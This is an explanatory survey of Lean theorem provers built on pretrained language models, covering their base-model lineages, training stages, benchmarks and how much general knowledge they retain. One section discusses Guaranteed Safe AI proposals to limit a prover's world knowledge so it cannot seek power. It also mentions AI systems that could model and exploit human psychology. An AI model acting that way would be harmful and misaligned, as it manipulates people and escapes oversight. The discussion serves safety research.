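# Lean theorem provers built on internet-pretrained language models: what they inherit and what they keep

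## Lean provers, base models and the meaning of retention

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A Lean theorem prover, or prover, is a language model specialized to write such proofs. Well-known examples are DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. Hardly any strong provers were trained from scratch. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) describe a small prover that they did train from scratch, and they concede that the stronger provers with downloadable weights were built from large pretrained language models. A prover's base model is the model whose weights it starts from. Some base models have only been trained to predict internet text, and others have also been tuned for chat.

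A base model can usually do many things unrelated to Lean, such as write English, work through a word problem and name the river that runs through Vienna. The prover's developers then train it at length on formal proofs and count how many theorems it can prove, but they seldom measure anything else. Retention is how much of the model's other knowledge and abilities survives this training. The evidence on retention is patchy, and interpreting it requires some background on Lean, on the training, and on what "survives" could mean.

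### What Lean checks

Kripner and Straka print a short proof that came out of their prover's training. The theorem states that x² + 49 equals (x + 7i)(x − 7i) for every complex number x. With a shorter name than the original's, it reads:

```lean
theorem factor_example (x : ℂ) :
    x ^ 2 + 49 = (x + 7 * Complex.I) * (x + -7 * Complex.I) := by
  rw [← sub_eq_zero]
  ring_nf
  norm_num
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. The three lines after it are tactics, commands that change what remains to be proved. The first moves everything to the left side of the equation, so the goal is now to show that the difference is zero. The second multiplies out the brackets and collects terms, which cancels x and leaves only 49 and a multiple of i². The third finishes the arithmetic using i² = −1. The search first produced thirty tactics, many of which moved terms back and forth, and a pruning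 routine removed twenty-seven. Lean accepts both versions of the proof.

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type. Each tactic fills in part of the value and may leave holes, which are the goals still open. When no hole remains, a trusted core program called the kernel checks that the value has the stated type. The mathematician Emily Riehl explained the appeal of proof assistants like this in Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*: human experts engineered them without any AI, and they go through the logic of a proof line by line. On this view, a mathematician who receives a doubtful machine-written argument could throw it away and ask for a formalized one.

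Most proofs use results that have already been proved. The name `sub_eq_zero` above refers to a lemma in Mathlib, Lean's main community library, which according to Kripner and Straka holds more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs. Much of a prover's skill lies in choosing the right lemma from that library and spelling its name correctly.

Lean's kernel checks only whether a given proof establishes a given formal statement. It doesn't check whether the statement captures what someone had in mind, and its verdict doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. A student, a blind search and a language model that can also write poetry get the same verdict for the same text. Accepted proofs therefore show that a prover could write them, but they give no evidence of what else it knows.

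The kernel also has to decide whether a proof is accepted. Kripner and Straka's prover applied tactics one at a time through an interface called the Lean REPL. An early version of the interface did not run the kernel on each tactic's result, and it accepted 12 incorrect proofs of benchmark problems. Full Lean rejected the one printed in their paper. They changed the interface and now recheck every proof in Lean itself. This matters a lot in training, because a prover learns to produce whatever the check accepts.

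### From base model to prover

Training usually has four stages. In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large text corpus. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, continues the same kind of training on chosen examples, mostly Lean statements with proofs that Lean has accepted. In expert iteration, the prover attempts many problems, and the proofs Lean accepts become new fine-tuning data. Reinforcement learning against Lean also starts from the model's own attempts, but adjusts the weights using a reward that depends on whether Lean accepts each one. Projects may skip, merge or repeat stages. From SFT onwards, the examples are mostly about Lean unless the developers deliberately mix in other material, and the Lean reward does not measure the quality of the model's English or its knowledge of subjects such as geography.

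Provers also differ in what they write. Some produce a whole proof at once, often after a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the final proof, usually in natural language. Others propose one tactic, let Lean apply it, look at the new goals and continue. Kripner and Straka built a stepwise prover of this kind and capped each tactic at 24 tokens. A model used this way never needs to write an English sentence, even if it still can, whereas a prover that writes a chain of thought has to retain at least some ability to use language.

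### How researchers score provers

The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) defines pass@k for a single theorem as 1 if Lean accepts any of the k attempts and 0 otherwise. The score on a benchmark is the average over its theorems.

Suppose a prover makes four attempts at each of four theorems. Lean accepts its first attempt at theorem A, its third at B and its fourth at C, and rejects all four at D. Pass@1 is 25%, since only A is proved on the first attempt. Pass@2 is still 25%, pass@3 is 50% and pass@4 is 75%. A large k can make an unreliable ability look reliable. If each attempt at a theorem has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts works is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. This is reasonable for proofs, because Lean automatically identifies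 the one that works, but a user who asks a question in plain English has no such check on the answers.

The definition of one attempt also varies. Kripner and Straka's prover reaches 50.8% at pass@16 on the miniF2F benchmark, but each attempt is a tree search of 512 iterations. Sixteen plain samples from a whole-proof model would take a very different amount of computation.

Nearly everybody reports results on MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems from mathematical olympiads and undergraduate courses, which its makers formalized in several proof languages. Other groups later ported it to Lean 4, the current version of the language, and corrected some statements, so scores from different papers do not always refer to the same problems. The half usually used for testing has 244 problems. The strongest systems have little room left to improve on the benchmark. Kripner and Straka cite 88.1% at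 pass@32 for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 99.6% for Seed-Prover.

ProofNet covers undergraduate mathematics and pairs each formal statement with an informal one, so it is useful for autoformalization (machine translation from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean) as well as for proving. Pham and colleagues list 186 problems and a 37.1% success rate for a strong prover. Their table also lists a miniF2F score of 90.4%, well below Seed-Prover's, so the ProofNet figure may be out of date too.

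A prover that scores well on competition problems may still do poorly on other Lean problems. Pham and colleagues gave four provers the statements of classical theorems without the many supporting lemmas that their proofs normally rely on. At pass@64, versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover with seven or eight billion parameters each proved 5.3% of them. When the researchers added the relevant earlier results to the statements as assumptions, the scores rose to 26.3%, 12.3% and 7.0% respectively. If ability transfers this unevenly within Lean, a miniF2F score is a poor guide to what a model can do outside Lean.

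### Four things a prover can retain

Retention is how much of an ability or body of knowledge from the base model remains in the prover. The base model had several quite different ones that could be lost, so retention is not a single quantity.

Retention can refer to four different things. The first is fluency in natural language, the ability to produce and understand coherent prose. The second is behaviours such as following instructions, staying in a requested format, or calling a tool, which means writing a structured request that an outside program, such as a lemma search, carries out. The third is informal mathematical skill, the ability to solve a problem in ordinary words and symbols without Lean. The fourth is knowledge of facts about the world, such as dates, chemistry, how companies work, and what people tend to believe and what upsets them.

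A prover can keep some of its base model's abilities while losing others. Informal mathematics is close to a prover's main task, and writing a chain of thought exercises it constantly. Tool calls may never occur in the formal training data. Lean training creates no pressure to use world knowledge, but also no direct pressure to remove it.

They are also hard to measure separately. To pass a quiz on world history, a model must know the facts, but it must also read the question, answer in prose, and stop after answering. A prover that has learned to answer everything with a theorem will score zero even if every date is intact in its weights.

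### Suppression and erasure

A lost ability may be suppressed or erased. It is suppressed if it no longer shows in the model's behaviour but returns with little training, and erased if relearning it takes about as much training as a model without it would need.

Suppose two provers both reply with Lean code when asked for the capital of Peru. In the first, fine-tuning changed only what kind of text the model produces and left the association between Peru and Lima intact. In the second, training overwrote the association. Both provers give the same output, so failing the behavioural test cannot distinguish the two cases, and asking more questions of the same kind does not help. Success is more informative, because a prover that reliably gives correct answers it could not have guessed has the knowledge.

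An experimenter has to intervene to tell the cases apart. The easiest way is to change the prompt, for example by supplying the first words of an English answer and seeing whether the model continues it. Researchers can also look for the information in the network's internal activations. The most direct test is to retrain the model a little and see how fast the ability comes back. Tool use returned this way in Goedel-Prover-V2.

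Retraining a model to test what it has kept can mislead, because if the new examples contain the answers, the model may simply be learning them. A sound design would fine-tune the model on a few hundred geography questions and then test it on chemistry. If it can answer the chemistry questions again, the geography examples cannot have taught it the chemistry, so they must have restored the habit of answering. It is harder to keep the training examples separate from the test in this way for a behaviour like tool calling, and the experiment needs a comparable model that never had the behaviour, trained on the same few examples, as a control. Even then, the result is a matter of degree, because Lean training may erase rare facts and only suppress common ones.

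### Why people ask

Part of the interest comes from proposals for safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to come with a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, that they meet a safety specification relative to a mathematical model of the world. Producing such guarantees takes highly specialized labour, and the researchers suggest that AI could do much of it. To keep that AI from becoming a danger itself, they consider an agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover and may only add to a library of formal facts. It would be trained only on mathematics and computer science, including material in natural language. It would therefore lack "any significant knowledge of the outside world beyond these restricted domains", which would limit its potential to seek power.

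*Provably safe systems* (2023) lists theorem proving among the things that language models can already do, in the same sentence as deceiving and manipulating people. The discussion around *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* singles out systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could "model and exploit human psychology", and an objector there asks how anyone would write a formal specification against that. A system that had learned next to nothing about people would only partly avoid this problem, because it would still run on ordinary, hackable computers. Lean can check a system's proofs however much the system has learned about people, but people would still have to read any explanations that came with them.

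The recipe that Dalrymple and colleagues outline does not obviously achieve this, because they assume that both the prover and the model that translates informal mathematics for it will be large language models. A language model need not be trained on the whole internet, though. Kripner and Straka's prover was trained on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then on proof steps from Mathlib, which comes fairly close to the restricted training data. Even that data contains traces of the outside world, since mathematical prose has human authors and human examples, and a lemma name like `add_comm` is abbreviated English.

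A prover that starts from a general base model does not meet the condition by construction. The base model already had the knowledge, so a safety argument would have to show that later training removed it. Suppression would not be enough, because anyone with the weights could undo it with a little more training. Outsiders also cannot list what would need to be removed. Kripner and Straka point out, in discussing benchmark problems, that nobody can audit the undisclosed corpora behind several open provers. The same is true of whatever those corpora contained about people.

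## The base models behind the main provers

The best-known open provers descend from two families of language models, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen. A prover's name doesn't reliably show which base model it came from. The smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 goes back to a programming model, while the larger version, almost a hundred times its size, started as a general model. Goedel-Prover switched from DeepSeek to Qwen between its first and second versions. A prover can't retain what its base model never had, so it helps to know what text each base model was trained on and how it did on ordinary tests.

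### From a code model to a mathematics model

The longest documented chain starts with DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a general seven-billion-parameter language model. In *DeepSeek-Coder*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) continued its pretraining on 2 trillion tokens to produce a programming model, DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5. (Their conclusion has "2 billion", apparently a slip.) Source code made up 70% of the new text. Another 10% came from Markdown files and the question-and-answer network StackExchange, 7% was prose about code, 7% was prose about mathematics, and the remaining 6%, or 120 billion tokens, was ordinary Chinese and English text.

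The same group had earlier trained programming models from scratch on 87% source code, 10% English text about code and 3% Chinese text unrelated to code. Comparing one of similar size with DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 gives a rough idea of how much starting from a general model helped. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the from-scratch model scored 36.6% and DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 scored 49.1%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, they scored 53.8% and 69.9%. DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 was slightly worse at programming. The comparison isn't clean, because the data mix and the training objective also changed. Still, Guo and colleagues concluded that the best programming models are those built on strong general ones.

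The code collection for this family's from-scratch models held about half a gigabyte of Lean out of 798 gigabytes, from repositories created before February 2023. Version 1.5 probably drew on the same collection. If so, the family was trained on Lean well before anyone tried to build a prover from it.

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned the programming model into a mathematical one. They got most of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where the mathematics was hard to find. To find it, they trained a fastText classifier, a small and fast program that judges a page by its words and short runs of words. Its positive examples were 500,000 documents from OpenWebMath, an existing collection of mathematical web text, and its negative examples were 500,000 random Common Crawl pages. Removing duplicates from Common Crawl left 40 billion pages, which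 they ranked by classifier score. They kept the top-ranked pages, totaling 40 billion tokens in the first round.

That round missed many pages because the starting examples were not varied enough. The researchers grouped the archive by website and flagged every site where they had already collected more than 10% of the pages, such as MathOverflow. They marked by hand which parts of those sites were mathematical, added the missed pages to the positive examples and trained a better classifier. Nearly 98% of the pages selected in the fourth round had already been selected in the third, so they stopped there, with 35.5 million pages containing 120 billion tokens. That was roughly one in every 1,100 of the archive's pages.

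The classifier selects whole pages. Shao and colleagues removed passages that shared a run of ten words with benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but they describe no step that strips non-mathematical content from a mathematical page. Presumably, forum threads kept their author names, asides and arguments, and exam sheets kept their questions about trains and bank loans. So the mathematical part of the corpus was a source of some world knowledge too, though nobody has measured how much.

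The final training run used 500 billion tokens. The selected web pages supplied 56% of them, so the model was trained on each page a little over twice on average. Code from GitHub supplied 20%, papers from the preprint server arXiv 10%, and a collection of mathematical code 4%. The remaining 10% was natural-language text from Common Crawl in English and Chinese. This run produced DeepSeekMath-Base, which also has seven billion parameters.

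It scored 54.9% on MMLU, up from 42.9% for the programming-model checkpoint it started from. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that training on mathematics also improves general language understanding. But a good part of the gain may have another cause, because the checkpoint came from just before the last phase of the programming model's training, when the learning rate falls and scores usually jump. The finished programming model scored 49.1%, so the gain over that model is about 6 points rather than 12. It is also unclear how much of the gain is general, because MMLU includes mathematics and science subjects.

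Shao and colleagues credit the 20% of code in the training mix with preserving DeepSeekMath-Base's programming ability. This holds against the unfinished checkpoint they started from, since the score on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, stayed at exactly 52.6%. But the finished version of that programming model reached 60.4%, well above DeepSeekMath-Base. Whenever a prover's developers start from an unfinished checkpoint, how much ability the model kept depends in the same way on which version it is compared with.

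### The formal-language stage and the provers built on it

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) created DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base by further pretraining DeepSeekMath-Base on code and mathematical prose, with a focus on the formal languages Lean, Isabelle and Metamath. They describe this stage in one short paragraph without giving the number of tokens or the proportions of the mix, so it is unknown whether the mix still included any general text.

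Without any fine-tuning, the new base solved 29.7% of the miniF2F test problems and 9.7% of those in ProofNet at pass@128, given three worked proofs in the prompt. The ProofNet figure needs a caveat because the worked proofs in those prompts came from the finished prover that Xin and colleagues later trained from this same base. They evaluated the base, the fine-tuned model and the final prover on these formal benchmarks and released the weights of all three, so anyone could run MMLU on them to measure how Lean training affected the models' general knowledge.

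At least three provers start from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, including Xin and colleagues' own prover and the first Goedel-Prover, from a group led by Princeton researchers. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran eight rounds of expert iteration. In every round, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base afresh on the enlarged collection of proofs instead of continuing to train the latest prover. The final model is therefore a single fine-tuning run away from the base, and any damage to its general abilities comes from that run and doesn't accumulate across rounds.

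The third is DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, extended the context length of the V1.5 base, the amount of text it can handle at once, from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. They then fine-tuned it on proof attempts that their much larger prover had produced during reinforcement learning, and put it through the same reinforcement learning stage as the larger prover. The small prover learned much of its proving from a model of the newest generation, but its weights derive from the 2024 programming model. Its knowledge of subjects other than mathematics probably does too, because proof attempts are unlikely to teach it much about them.

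Shao and colleagues also made an instruction-tuned version of DeepSeekMath, trained on 776,000 worked problems, many of them with calls to Python, but these three provers all descend from the base model. After seeing a few examples, the base model solved 66.9% of GSM8K by writing a Python program for each problem. Without Python, it solved 64.2% of GSM8K and 36.2% of MATH, a set of competition problems. Provers in this line started with these levels of informal skill, although the formal-language stage may have changed them.

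### DeepSeek-V3-Base and the large DeepSeek prover

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B has a much simpler lineage. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned it directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a raw pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the base model's pretraining corpus at 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly English and Chinese. The corpus has a larger share of mathematics and code than that of the company's previous model, and a wider range of other languages. The report doesn't break the corpus down by source, so the share of general text is unknown.

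Even a small share of general text in the larger model's corpus would far exceed what the small prover was trained on. If only a tenth of the corpus were general text, that would be almost 1.5 trillion tokens. The portions marked as general in the DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 and DeepSeekMath runs add up to 170 billion, though that total excludes DeepSeek-LLM's own pretraining and the prose in the mathematical and programming categories. The larger model also has far more parameters to store what it learns.

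DeepSeek-V3-Base scores 87.1% on MMLU, against 54.9% for DeepSeekMath-Base. Each question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, these scores correspond to knowing about 83% and 40% of the answers, respectively. That is a crude model of test-taking, but it shows why the two sizes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 need separate baselines. If both provers scored 50% on MMLU today, the small one would have kept most of its advantage over guessing, while the large one would have lost more than half.

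DeepSeek also makes a chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from DeepSeek-V3-Base by fine-tuning it on 1.5 million examples, including creative writing and role-play, and then applying reinforcement learning. The prover does not inherit the chat model's weights, but Ren and colleagues used text the chat model generated. They had it break hard problems into smaller steps, then joined its reasoning to Lean proofs of those steps. This gave them hundreds of examples of a chain of thought that ends in a formal proof.

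### The Qwen line

Kimina-Prover Preview, which has 72 billion parameters, starts from Qwen2.5-72B. The name suggests the raw pretrained model, since Qwen2.5 chat models carry the suffix "Instruct", but a name is weak evidence. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team, describes a Qwen3 corpus of 36 trillion tokens, twice the size of Qwen2.5's. The Qwen2.5 corpus therefore has about 18 trillion tokens. It covers 29 languages. The raw 72B model scores 86.1% on MMLU in the Qwen team's evaluation.

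There are also smaller Kimina provers, trained on the outputs of a larger one. Ren and colleagues list a distilled 7B version of the Preview, which reaches 63.1% on miniF2F at pass@32. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives 68.9% for the full 72B model, also at pass@32. The two are close as provers, but there is no reason to expect them to be close in anything else. This kind of distillation copies the behaviour in the training examples, which here is writing Lean proofs. The small model's knowledge of the world comes from whatever small model it started as, and within the Qwen2.5 series the 7B base model scores 74.2% on MMLU, 12 points below the 72B one.

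For Goedel-Prover-V2, Lin and colleagues switched to the Qwen3 series and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Both were pretrained on the 36-trillion-token Qwen3 corpus, which covers 119 languages and dialects. Pretraining had three stages. The first used more than 30 trillion tokens to give the models language proficiency and general world knowledge. The second used about 5 trillion tokens with a higher proportion of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. The third used hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents to extend the context length to 32,768 tokens.

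Some of this text came from other Qwen models rather than directly from human writing on the internet. The Qwen team used a vision model to extract text from PDF-like documents and a Qwen2.5 model to clean it up, which yielded trillions of tokens. Qwen2.5 models and their mathematical and programming variants wrote trillions more, including textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code. Qwen3 therefore learned about the world partly from text that older models wrote. The team labelled over 30 trillion tokens by field, educational value and safety to choose the mixture, but its report doesn't break down the result by subject.

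The Qwen3 base models score 76.9% on MMLU at 8 billion parameters and 83.6% at 32 billion. The 8B model is about the size of DeepSeekMath-Base but scores 22 points higher on MMLU. It is also much better at informal mathematics, scoring 60.8% on MATH against 36.2%. The 8B Goedel-Prover-V2 therefore started with much more general knowledge and informal mathematical ability that it could lose in training than the 7B DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did, though the two may look similar on a miniF2F leaderboard.

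### The lineages side by side

The table lists the base-model scores that their developers published. The MMLU figure is for DeepSeekMath-Base for the first three provers, and for the raw Qwen3 models for the two versions of Goedel-Prover-V2. In each case, that model is one step before the prover's immediate base.

| Prover | Immediate base | Original pretrained model | Pretraining tokens | General text | MMLU |
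|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base | DeepSeek-LLM-7B, via DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 and DeepSeekMath-Base | DeepSeek-LLM's own, then 2 trillion, 0.5 trillion and an unstated formal stage | 6% of the 2 trillion, 10% of the 0.5 trillion | 54.9% |
| Goedel-Prover (first version) | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base | as above | as above | as above | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, with longer context | as above | as above | as above | 54.9% |
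| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 14.8 trillion | no breakdown; mostly English and Chinese | 87.1% |
| Kimina-Prover Preview (72B) | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | about 18 trillion | share unknown; 29 languages | 86.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 trillion | no breakdown; over 30 trillion in the general stage | 76.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B-Base | 36 trillion | as above | 83.6% |

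The MMLU column is reasonably comparable from row to row. DeepSeek and the Qwen team both tested the base Qwen2.5-72B, and they got 85.0% and 86.1%. Scores on other tests are less comparable. On MATH, the same model scored 54.4% in DeepSeek's evaluation and 62.1% in the Qwen team's. Differences in prompts and grading can cause a gap that large. A prover that scores 8 points below its base model's published MATH result, on someone's own version of the test, therefore hasn't been shown to have forgotten anything. Measuring forgetting requires testing both models with the same prompts and grading.

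MMLU is also an imperfect measure of what a model knows, because its questions are multiple choice and a model that reasons well can often eliminate the three wrong answers. On TriviaQA, the model must supply the fact itself, without answer options or documents to consult. In DeepSeek's evaluation, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3-Base are only 2 points apart on MMLU, but they score 71.9% and 82.9% on TriviaQA. DeepSeek's previous model, DeepSeek-V2-Base, trails Qwen2.5-72B by almost 7 points on MMLU but beats it by 8 on TriviaQA.

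So a base model can be good at exams but comparatively weak at recalling facts, and Lean training could affect these abilities differently. A prover trained to reason carefully might keep its MMLU score but lose some recall of rare facts. This is speculation, but it is a reason to test provers on questions like TriviaQA's as well. For DeepSeekMath-Base and the raw Qwen3 models, their developers' chosen benchmarks do not include TriviaQA, so a before-and-after comparison would have to start by testing the base model.

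### Raw models and chat models as starting points

Goedel-Prover-V2 also differs from the DeepSeek provers in that its training apparently began with finished chat and reasoning models rather than raw ones. The raw models in the Qwen3 series carry the suffix "Base", and Goedel-Prover-V2 names its starting models without that suffix.

After pretraining, the Qwen team trained the largest Qwen3 models in four more stages. It first fine-tuned them on long chains of thought in mathematics, code, logic and science, then applied reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third stage was fine-tuning on a mixture that included instruction-following, translation, creative writing, question answering and role-play. After this stage, users could switch the long reasoning on or off. The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Smaller Qwen3 models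 learned most of this by imitating larger ones.

A raw model such as DeepSeek-V3-Base only continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or write more questions, as in an exam paper. Researchers get useful work out of such models by putting examples in the prompt, as Xin and colleagues did with three worked proofs. The finished Qwen3 models answer without examples, keep to a requested format and write a long chain of thought by default.

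It follows that the same silence can mean different things in different provers. If DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B ignores a request to call a search tool, it may not have lost anything, because it came from a raw model that had no particular training in following such requests. The weights of the DeepSeek chat model, which did have training in following instructions, are on another branch of the family. If Goedel-Prover-V2 ignores the same request, that looks like a real loss. The Qwen team trained its models for work with tools, and its flagship scored 70.8 on BFCL, a test of calling outside functions correctly. (The flagship is much larger than either of the models that became Goedel-Prover-V2, so their own level was probably lower.)

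Raw and finished models differ less than their names suggest. Qwen3's pretraining text included synthetic instructions and question-answer pairs, so even its raw versions had plenty of practice with something like a conversation. DeepSeekMath-Base, also a raw model, could write Python for an outside interpreter to run when given a few examples. A fair test of what a prover retains from a raw model would therefore include examples in the prompts for both. Without them, the raw model itself might fail, and the comparison would be meaningless.

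Starting from a chat model also affects how a prover learns to reason. Qwen3 already produced long chains of thought about mathematics before Lin and colleagues trained it into Goedel-Prover-V2, so fine-tuning only had to adapt that habit to Lean. DeepSeek-V3-Base had no such training and got its first formal chains of thought from examples made with the DeepSeek chat model. Goedel-Prover-V2 may therefore have needed to change less to become a prover, and so kept more of what it started with. But its chat behaviour could equally have been the first thing it lost, since that behaviour was added after pretraining and took far less data to instil.

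### Inheritance through text, and AlphaProof

A prover can inherit from other models through its training data as well as its weights. Goedel-Prover-V2 has Qwen weights, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote its first training proofs. The first proofs for the original Goedel-Prover likewise came from DeepSeek's earlier prover. To get statements for it to prove, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B into two models that translate informal statements into Lean, one of them trained on examples written by Anthropic's Claude. A Qwen chat model then checked whether each Lean statement matched its informal original.

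A prover can inherit from another model by starting from its weights or by training on text it generated. Training on a model's Lean proofs passes on what the proofs contain, such as their style, the tactics they use most, and perhaps a way of writing out plans. It does not pass on facts that never appear in them, such as the capital of Peru. A prover's knowledge of the world therefore depends mainly on the weights it starts from, but the text may matter more for its habits of reasoning.

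AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, reached medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It relies on two language models. A fine-tuned version of Gemini, Google's general model, translates informal problems into formal Lean statements, giving the system many problems to practise on. A separate pretrained network looks for the proofs, so the description of AlphaProof as "built on Gemini", which people sometimes use, fits only the translation step. The proof network learns by combining tree search with reinforcement learning, a method taken from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

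Gemini's role is therefore similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder in the first Goedel-Prover. It affects which statements AlphaProof's proving network trains on, but its knowledge of people, places and history stays in its own weights. Any world knowledge in the proving network has to come from that network's own pretraining. A safety argument would still have to treat the two models separately, because a complete system that accepts problems in English receives them through a general language model, even if the proving network is narrow.

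### What remains undisclosed

Each open prover above has a publicly named immediate base, but the earlier training is less fully documented. For the DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 family, the size and composition of the formal-language stage, which came between the last published MMLU score and the first prover, are unpublished. For the provers built on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, the composition of the training corpora, which run to tens of trillions of tokens, is unpublished. Testing can partly make up for the first gap because the weights of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base are public. The second gap is harder to fill this way, because a test covers only the questions someone thought to include.

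The initial training corpus of Kripner and Straka's NanoProof is 3,600 times smaller than Qwen3's, so it is easier to search the text and check whether the model could have learned about a particular subject. For a prover that started from Qwen3 or DeepSeek-V3, it is safer to assume that the base model had seen nearly every common subject. The remaining question is how Lean training then changed the model.

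## What a pretrained start adds to proving ability

Pretraining makes a prover better, and even general web text contributes a good part of the gain. The cleanest evidence dates from 2020 and comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters, working in a formal language other than Lean. No comparable experiment seems to exist for current Lean provers. There are results for a small prover with very little pretraining and for general models that prove theorems without specialization, but these systems differ in too many other ways for the difference in their scores to show how much pretraining adds.

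### The GPT-f experiment

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, a language model that proves theorems in Metamath. Each step of a Metamath proof applies an earlier theorem by substituting terms for its variables. Metamath has no powerful tactics like Lean's `ring`, so its proofs are about 10 to 20 times as long as the informal mathematics, compared with one to three times in Lean.

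They trained models of two sizes from four starts. The first was random weights, and the second was pretraining on 260 billion tokens of general web text from Common Crawl. The other two continued from the web-text model for 16 billion more tokens, either on GitHub code alone or on WebMath, an equal mix of GitHub code, arXiv mathematics papers, and Math StackExchange questions and answers. Every model then trained on the same Metamath data, about 3 million proof steps from 38,000 theorems plus a small number of machine-generated arithmetic and algebra exercises. Training stopped once the model's predictions on unseen proofs no longer improved.

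Each model's score was based on four proof searches for each of about 1,000 held-out theorems. Each search could work on up to 128 goals, with 32 suggested steps for each goal.

| Start | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 28.96% | 31.58% |
| General web text | 32.34% | 39.61% |
| General web text, then GitHub code | 33.61% | 41.55% |
| General web text, then WebMath | 34.79% | 42.56% |

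The best pretrained start added 11 points to the larger model's score. Pretraining on general web text alone added 8, though very little of that text can have been about formal proof. For the smaller model, the gains were 6 and 3 points.

Pretraining also made model size more useful. Going from 160 to 700 million parameters added less than 3 points when training started from random weights, but almost 8 after pretraining on WebMath. However, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than the 700-million one. Polu and Sutskever suspect that the proof library was too small for it.

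Mathematical text helped much more per token than general text, at least as a second stage of training. For the larger model, 260 billion tokens of general text added 8 points, and a further 16 billion tokens of WebMath added 3. But the WebMath models had already trained on all the general text, so the experiment can't show what mathematical text would have achieved alone.

It's less clear what the models took from pretraining. Polu and Sutskever think the models learned features of the text that are useful for formal reasoning, but concede that most of these may be shallow and syntactic. They see a hint of something deeper in the better results from pretraining on WebMath than on pure code. The gap appears at both model sizes, but it is only about one point, or ten theorems out of a thousand, so I would call it no more than a hint.

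Two rounds of training on its own proofs (expert iteration), combined with a learned estimate of which goals are provable, raised the smaller WebMath model from 34.8% to 40.7%, about as much as pretraining had added. The paper doesn't report the same training for a model that started from random weights, so it's unknown whether this training would have closed the gap between the two starts or widened it.

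### Mathematical text and Lean data

*Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) is the closest early comparison for Lean. It used Lean 3, the predecessor of the current version, and models with 837 million parameters. None of the models started from random weights. Some had trained only on the general English text used for GPT-3, and others had also trained on WebMath for 72 billion tokens.

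The researchers mainly wanted to get more training data out of Mathlib. From its machine-checked proofs they generated nine kinds of extra exercise, such as filling in a missing piece of a proof, choosing the next lemma or guessing a theorem's name. They mixed these with the usual task of predicting the next tactic. They report success rates with and without WebMath pretraining in only one setup, which used seven of the nine exercises. The model without WebMath proved 40.4% of the 3,071 held-out theorems, and the model with it proved 46.0%.

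For the other setups, Han and colleagues give the validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts proof steps it hasn't trained on. WebMath cut the loss from 1.59 to 1.02 with tactic prediction alone, and from 1.07 to 0.91 with all nine exercises mixed in. Mathematical pretraining helped much less when the model had more formal data to learn from, but it still helped, and they conclude that the pretraining and the formal data complement each other.

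Today's provers train on far more Lean than was available in 2021, so their pretrained start might matter less than these figures suggest. But it could also matter more, because many current provers first reason at length in natural language, while GPT-f and its Lean successor wrote only formal steps. A model that starts from random weights would have to learn to reason in natural language too. I don't think the older results show which effect is larger.

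The order of pretraining may matter too. In DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues found that training a model on code before mathematics made it better at solving mathematical problems, whether or not it used Python. The problems were informal, so the result only indirectly supports the choice of a programming model as the ancestor of the DeepSeek provers.

### NanoProof's small start

NanoProof, by Kripner and Straka, is the closest current case of a prover without a large pretrained base. Its network has a billion parameters and was pretrained on the first 10 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC-Math-4+, a public collection of web text. A later Mathlib stage covers 258,000 proof steps. They also tried adding 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub between these stages, but saw no improvement and left it out of the final run.

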